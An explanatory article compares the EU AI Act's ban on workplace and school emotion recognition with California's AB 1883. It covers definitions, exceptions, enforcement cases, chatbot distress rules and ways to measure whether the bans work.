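Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025 to companies that sell such systems and to employers and schools that use them. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, did not include this ban in its 2021 proposal. Lawmakers added it later, citing the power that employers and schools have over workers and students, and doubts about the science.

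Emotion recognition elsewhere counts as high-risk. Companies that make high-risk systems must manage the risks, check their training data, keep records and allow for human oversight, among other duties. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in June the European Parliament approved the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that postponed them. The amendments came into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, which includes emotion recognition.

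The third tier is Article 50's duty to inform people, which the Omnibus did not delay. Since 2 August 2026, organisations that use emotion recognition have had to tell the people exposed to it. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the duty applies whether the software works in real time or afterwards. The broadband company must therefore tell callers even if it only analyses recordings. The notice does not have to explain what the system is for, and Article 50 gives callers no right to refuse. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover.

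### Which uses the ban covers

The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the European Commission interprets the ban. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. The Commission interprets "workplace" broadly, so that the ban also protects trainees, volunteers and job applicants. Under this interpretation, the enthusiasm score for recorded interviews is illegal in the EU.

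| Use | The Commission's view |
|---|---|
| A call centre tracks its agents' anger by voice or webcam | Banned |
| A call centre tracks its customers' anger by voice | Not banned, but high-risk |
| An employer infers applicants' emotions during recruitment | Banned |
| An agent practises with a tool, and the results never reach HR or affect her job | Not banned |
| A college requires students to use a language app that infers their emotions | Banned |
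| Someone chooses to use the same app at home | Not banned |
| An employer looks for signs of burnout or depression | Banned |
| A device measures stress in workers who handle dangerous chemicals | Allowed for safety, but not for judging performance |
| A camera detects that a driver is tired | Not emotion recognition |
| A broadcaster counts how often its newsreaders smile | Not emotion recognition |
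| Software infers from a missing smile that an employee is unhappy | Banned |

The Commission interprets the two exceptions narrowly. The safety exception covers protecting life and health, so an employer can't use it to justify looking for thieves. The medical exception requires a certified medical device and doesn't cover general monitoring of stress or well-being. Even if an employer wants to catch burnout early, the employee has no guarantee that the company won't use her score against her when it cuts jobs.

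The Commission would allow a tool that helps an autistic employee understand colleagues' emotions. This seems humane, but the tool infers the emotions of the colleagues, who have no medical need for it and may not want it.

Counting smiles may be the easiest way to evade the ban. A shop can use software to count its cashiers' smiles and give the totals to a manager, who then decides which cashiers are unhappy. The software hasn't inferred any emotion, but the cashiers have as much reason to keep smiling as if it had. The Commission has closed one similar loophole, so a vendor can't escape the ban by calling anger an "angry attitude".

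Other cases are less clear. The Future of Privacy Forum asks whether the ban covers software that predicts from an employee's face that she is about to resign. The Act's general definition of emotion recognition includes inferring intentions, but Article 5(1)(f) mentions only emotions. The Dutch data protection authority thinks the ban covers both. It is also unclear how the ban applies when emotion inference is a secondary feature, as in a program that mainly transcribes meetings.

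The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) place a wide range of uses in the high-risk tier, including police body cameras that flag an "aggressive posture", systems that look for aggression in a concert audience, and smartwatches that show their wearers how they feel. Such a watch is high-risk even if nobody else sees the result. Other laws may still forbid a use in this tier.

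### The dispute over biometric data

As the Commission reads the Act, all three tiers apply only to emotions inferred from biometric data. The Act defines biometric data as personal data from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The sound of someone's voice and the way they type count, but the content of what they write does not.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines biometric data more narrowly than the AI Act does. Under the GDPR, the data must also allow or confirm the unique identification of a person. The AI Act leaves this condition out, but under recital 14, part of its explanatory preamble, biometric data should be interpreted "in the light of" the GDPR.

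Suppose the broadband company's software measures the pitch and loudness of an agent's voice and then deletes the recording. The measurements might suggest that she is angry, but they probably could not identify her among thousands of people. They are biometric data under the AI Act's definition, so the ban applies, but they may not be under the GDPR's definition. The agent could then lose her protection even though her employer knows whose headset the measurements came from.

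The Future of Privacy Forum thinks the Commission disregarded recital 14. The Commission repeated its position in the 2026 draft, explaining that lawmakers wanted to cover systems that do not identify anyone. The Commission's reading seems stronger, since a recital can't override a law's articles and the narrower definition would exclude much of the software the ban targets. Still, a vendor facing a large fine would have a respectable argument in court.

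The exclusion of text may matter more in practice, because general-purpose models infer emotion mostly from words. An employer could transcribe an agent's calls, delete the audio and ask a chatbot how she felt. The Commission's example of permitted text analysis is a very different use, software that judges the tone of an article. A regulator could argue that the transcript also comes from processing the agent's voice, but nobody knows whether a court would agree.

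### California's AB 1883

California enacted AB 1883 on 30 September 2026. It forbids employers to use a "workplace surveillance tool" with AI to recognise, infer or predict an employee's emotional state. It also forbids them to collect neural data, meaning measurements of nervous system activity. A surveillance tool is anything that collects data about employees, including their communications and behaviour, other than through direct observation by a person. The law applies to public and private employers.

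Earlier versions of the law would also have restricted face recognition and the analysis of how people walk, and would have protected independent contractors. The final law protects an "employee", defined as a person employed by an employer, which seems to leave out contractors and job applicants.

The penalty is up to $500 for each violation, but the law does not explain how to count violations. The company could owe up to $50,000 for illegally scoring 100 agents if each agent counted as one violation, or up to $12.5 million if each counted as a new violation on each of 250 working days. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can also seek punitive damages, legal fees and court orders to stop the practice. Lawmakers removed a provision that let employees sue, but a leftover sentence mentions employees recovering a penalty.

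An exemption covers developing aircraft and products for defence, national security or space. It applies only where an employer reasonably needs the tool to comply with a federal law, regulation or binding contract, so an aircraft manufacturer can't rely on the exemption to monitor the mood of its canteen staff.

The safety clause is badly drafted. It permits surveillance tools "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban. If a warehouse installs software that detects rage in employees' voices to prevent fights, the software is legal on one reading because its purpose is safety. On another reading, safety tools are legal only if they do not infer emotions, so the software is illegal.

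The version that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in April clearly supported the second reading. Lawmakers then changed the wording, which makes the first reading more likely. If courts accept the first reading, many employers will claim that their emotion recognition software is for safety. The EU's exception at least requires employers to show that the tool is necessary and that nothing less intrusive would work.

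AB 1883 contains no start date. HR Dive notes that Californian laws typically take effect on 1 January of the following year, so AB 1883 will probably apply to employers from 1 January 2027.

### One product under both laws

Suppose the broadband company's agents message one another in a chat program. New software reads the messages, gives each agent a daily score such as "frustrated 0.7", and shows it to her manager.

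Using software to collect employees' communications and infer with AI how each of them feels will be illegal in California once the law applies, even if the software analyzes words instead of faces or voices. A score for a whole team might fall outside the ban, which concerns "an individual's emotional state", but not if the software first scores each person and then averages the results.

In the EU, the same product falls outside the emotion recognition ban because the content of a message is not biometric data. The duty to inform people about emotion recognition does not apply either. The software may still count as high-risk from December 2027 under a separate heading for tools for managing workers. If the vendor added typing rhythm to improve its scores, the ban would apply immediately.

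| Software | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Infers employees' moods from chat text | Not banned, but the GDPR applies | Banned |
| Infers employees' moods from voice or typing rhythm | Banned | Banned |
| Infers job applicants' emotions from voice | Banned | Apparently not covered |
| Infers customers' emotions from voice | High-risk, with a duty to inform | Not covered |
| Counts how often staff say "thank you" | Not emotion recognition | Probably not covered |

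The results differ because European lawmakers defined emotion recognition by the kind of data it uses, while California lawmakers defined the forbidden tool by how employers use it. California's approach suits general-purpose models better, since these models can infer a mood from almost any data, but it protects people only after they have been hired.

European employers may break the law if they use software to detect emotions in employees' chat messages. Italy's data protection authority has warned the start-up Myndoor about a plug-in that looks for signs of stress in what employees type in Slack or Teams. PPC Land's *Italy warns AI startup Slack stress-detection plug-in may violate two EU laws* reports that inspectors visited in June 2025 after press coverage suggested that public bodies were using the plug-in. Myndoor told them that the public body named in the reports had not bought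 it at that time.

People who work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders, get wider protection. From December 2026, according to the European Commission, an EU directive on platform work forbids platforms from using automated monitoring to process data about workers' emotional or psychological state, whether or not the data is biometric. A courier's messages may therefore be better protected than a call-centre agent's.

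### The Budapest Bank case and enforcement so far

In 2022, three years before the AI Act's ban applied, Hungary's data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had breached several GDPR principles by using AI to infer the emotions of customers and employees from recorded calls. It fined the bank 250 million forints and ordered it to stop analysing emotions in voices. The authority wanted the bank to weigh its own interests against those of employees in a separate assessment, because employees depend on their employer and are in a weaker position than customers.

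According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the authority treated the results as ordinary personal data that needed extra scrutiny because of the AI, and did not explicitly classify them as biometric data. This approach avoids the dispute over definitions and could also cover chat messages. It also protects customers, which the AI Act's ban does not. But a ban is simpler to apply, because under the GDPR a company can argue that its interests outweigh the harm, and a regulator then has to answer that argument case by case.

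Sources differ on when enforcement of the ban began. The Future of Privacy Forum gives August 2025, while EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) gives August 2026. Both dates have some basis, because the Act's rules on fines started to apply a year before most of its rules on inspections.

Nobody seems to have been fined under the emotion recognition ban yet. Denmark's digital agency announced its first completed inspections for forbidden AI practices in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, 2026), and telemarketing was among the industries it checked. Telemarketers could well use software that listens to their agents, but Article 5 also bans harmful manipulation of customers, so the inspections are weak evidence that anyone is enforcing this particular ban. UC Today's trade article *EU AI Act Shock* accuses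 much of the industry of quietly carrying on and hoping nobody will check.

National authorities do most of the checking. The EU's AI Office is responsible mainly when one company provides both the system and the general-purpose model behind it, or when the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes that researchers have warned this could lead to uneven enforcement across countries.

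### Rules that require chatbots to notice distress

Some lawmakers want software to be more responsive to people's emotions. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and to refer them to a crisis service. From July 2027, operators must also report how many referrals they made. A user harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000, a stronger remedy than AB 1883 gives employees. The law exempts bots that companies use only for customer service, so it would not apply to the broadband company's.

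SB 243 does not require general emotion recognition, because the duty it imposes depends on what a user expresses. A chatbot can respond to "I want to die" without estimating how sad the user is.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services that would require providers to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service, and to intervene in cases of extreme emotion or addiction. If a user talked of suicide, a person would have to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

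The right response depends on how often the software is wrong. Suppose a service has a million users, of whom 1,000 are in crisis in a given week. The software detects 80% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other users. That produces 800 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones, so only about 7% of the people flagged are in crisis. Showing everyone flagged a helpline number would do little harm and might save lives. Phoning the parents of nearly 10,000 people who were not in crisis would be much worse, and some users would learn never to mention sadness to the chatbot.

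Requiring chatbots to notice distress is consistent with forbidding employers to look for it, because a user in crisis gets a referral, while an employee's score goes to someone who can dismiss her. However, the chatbot requirement gives companies a reason to build and keep running the detection systems that privacy campaigners want removed. According to the European Commission's draft, a companion chatbot that infers distress from a user's voice may count as high-risk, but one that uses only text would not count as emotion recognition.

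### Objections from both sides

Campaigners such as ARTICLE 19 want a ban in every setting. Two European data protection bodies also wanted a broader ban than the one adopted. In a joint opinion on the proposed AI Act, they called inferring people's emotions "highly undesirable" and said it should be prohibited, except for well-defined uses in areas such as health and research.

Lawmakers' own reasoning supports these critics. The Act bans emotion recognition at work and in education partly because workers and students have little power to refuse it. Suspects facing a police body camera and travellers at a border have even less power, yet the Act treats emotion recognition in those settings as high-risk instead of banning it. Supporters of the narrower ban can reply that police sometimes protect people from immediate violence. That would justify an exception for systems shown to help police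 do this, but the evidence that a system can detect danger from a face is poor.

Some critics think European law already demands too much. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) objects to excessive requirements for high-risk systems and calls the Omnibus changes more cosmetic than real. On this view, the delay only gives companies longer to prepare for bad rules. But this complaint is mainly about the second tier and has little bearing on whether employers should be able to score their staff.

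California's AB 1883 clearly allows badge readers that don't infer emotions. Earlier versions of the bill banned tools that identified employees engaged in protected activities such as union organising. Cities and counties feared the bill would outlaw security cameras, key fobs, ID badges and even Slack, and business groups pointed out that a camera can't turn itself off during a strike. These were fair criticisms of the earlier versions, but the final law doesn't contain that ban.

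Some routine tools may still raise legal problems. Suppose the broadband company gives its staff a writing assistant that warns them when an email sounds angry. The assistant uses AI to process employees' communications, and a lawyer could argue that it infers their emotional state. The company could answer that the assistant assesses the email's tone, not the employee's emotions. That answer is convincing if only the writer sees the warning, but much less so if her manager gets a weekly total of warnings.

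### How to tell whether the bans work

The number of fines is a poor measure of compliance, because if there are none, employers may be obeying the law or inspectors may not be looking. Random inspections would be much more informative. If inspectors visited 100 randomly chosen call centres and found no emotion scoring of staff, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of call centres used it, provided they could recognise it.

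That condition matters because a vendor can rename "anger" as "call energy" and leave the model unchanged. Inspectors would need to check what the software measures and what managers do with the results. They could also pose as buyers and ask vendors to switch on emotion scoring for employees.

Researchers could make a better comparison in California by surveying call centres there and in neighbouring states now, before the law takes effect, and again two years later. If the share of call centres that score employees' emotions fell from 20% to 8% in California and from 20% to 17% elsewhere, the ban probably caused about nine of the twelve percentage points of California's drop. Researchers should also check whether companies moved the work to another state, as MorphCast moved its headquarters out of Italy after the EU's ban.

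The surveys should also ask employees whether they still feel they have to sound cheerful for a machine. Employers could comply with the ban by replacing emotion scores with counts of smiles and polite phrases, but their staff might not notice much difference.
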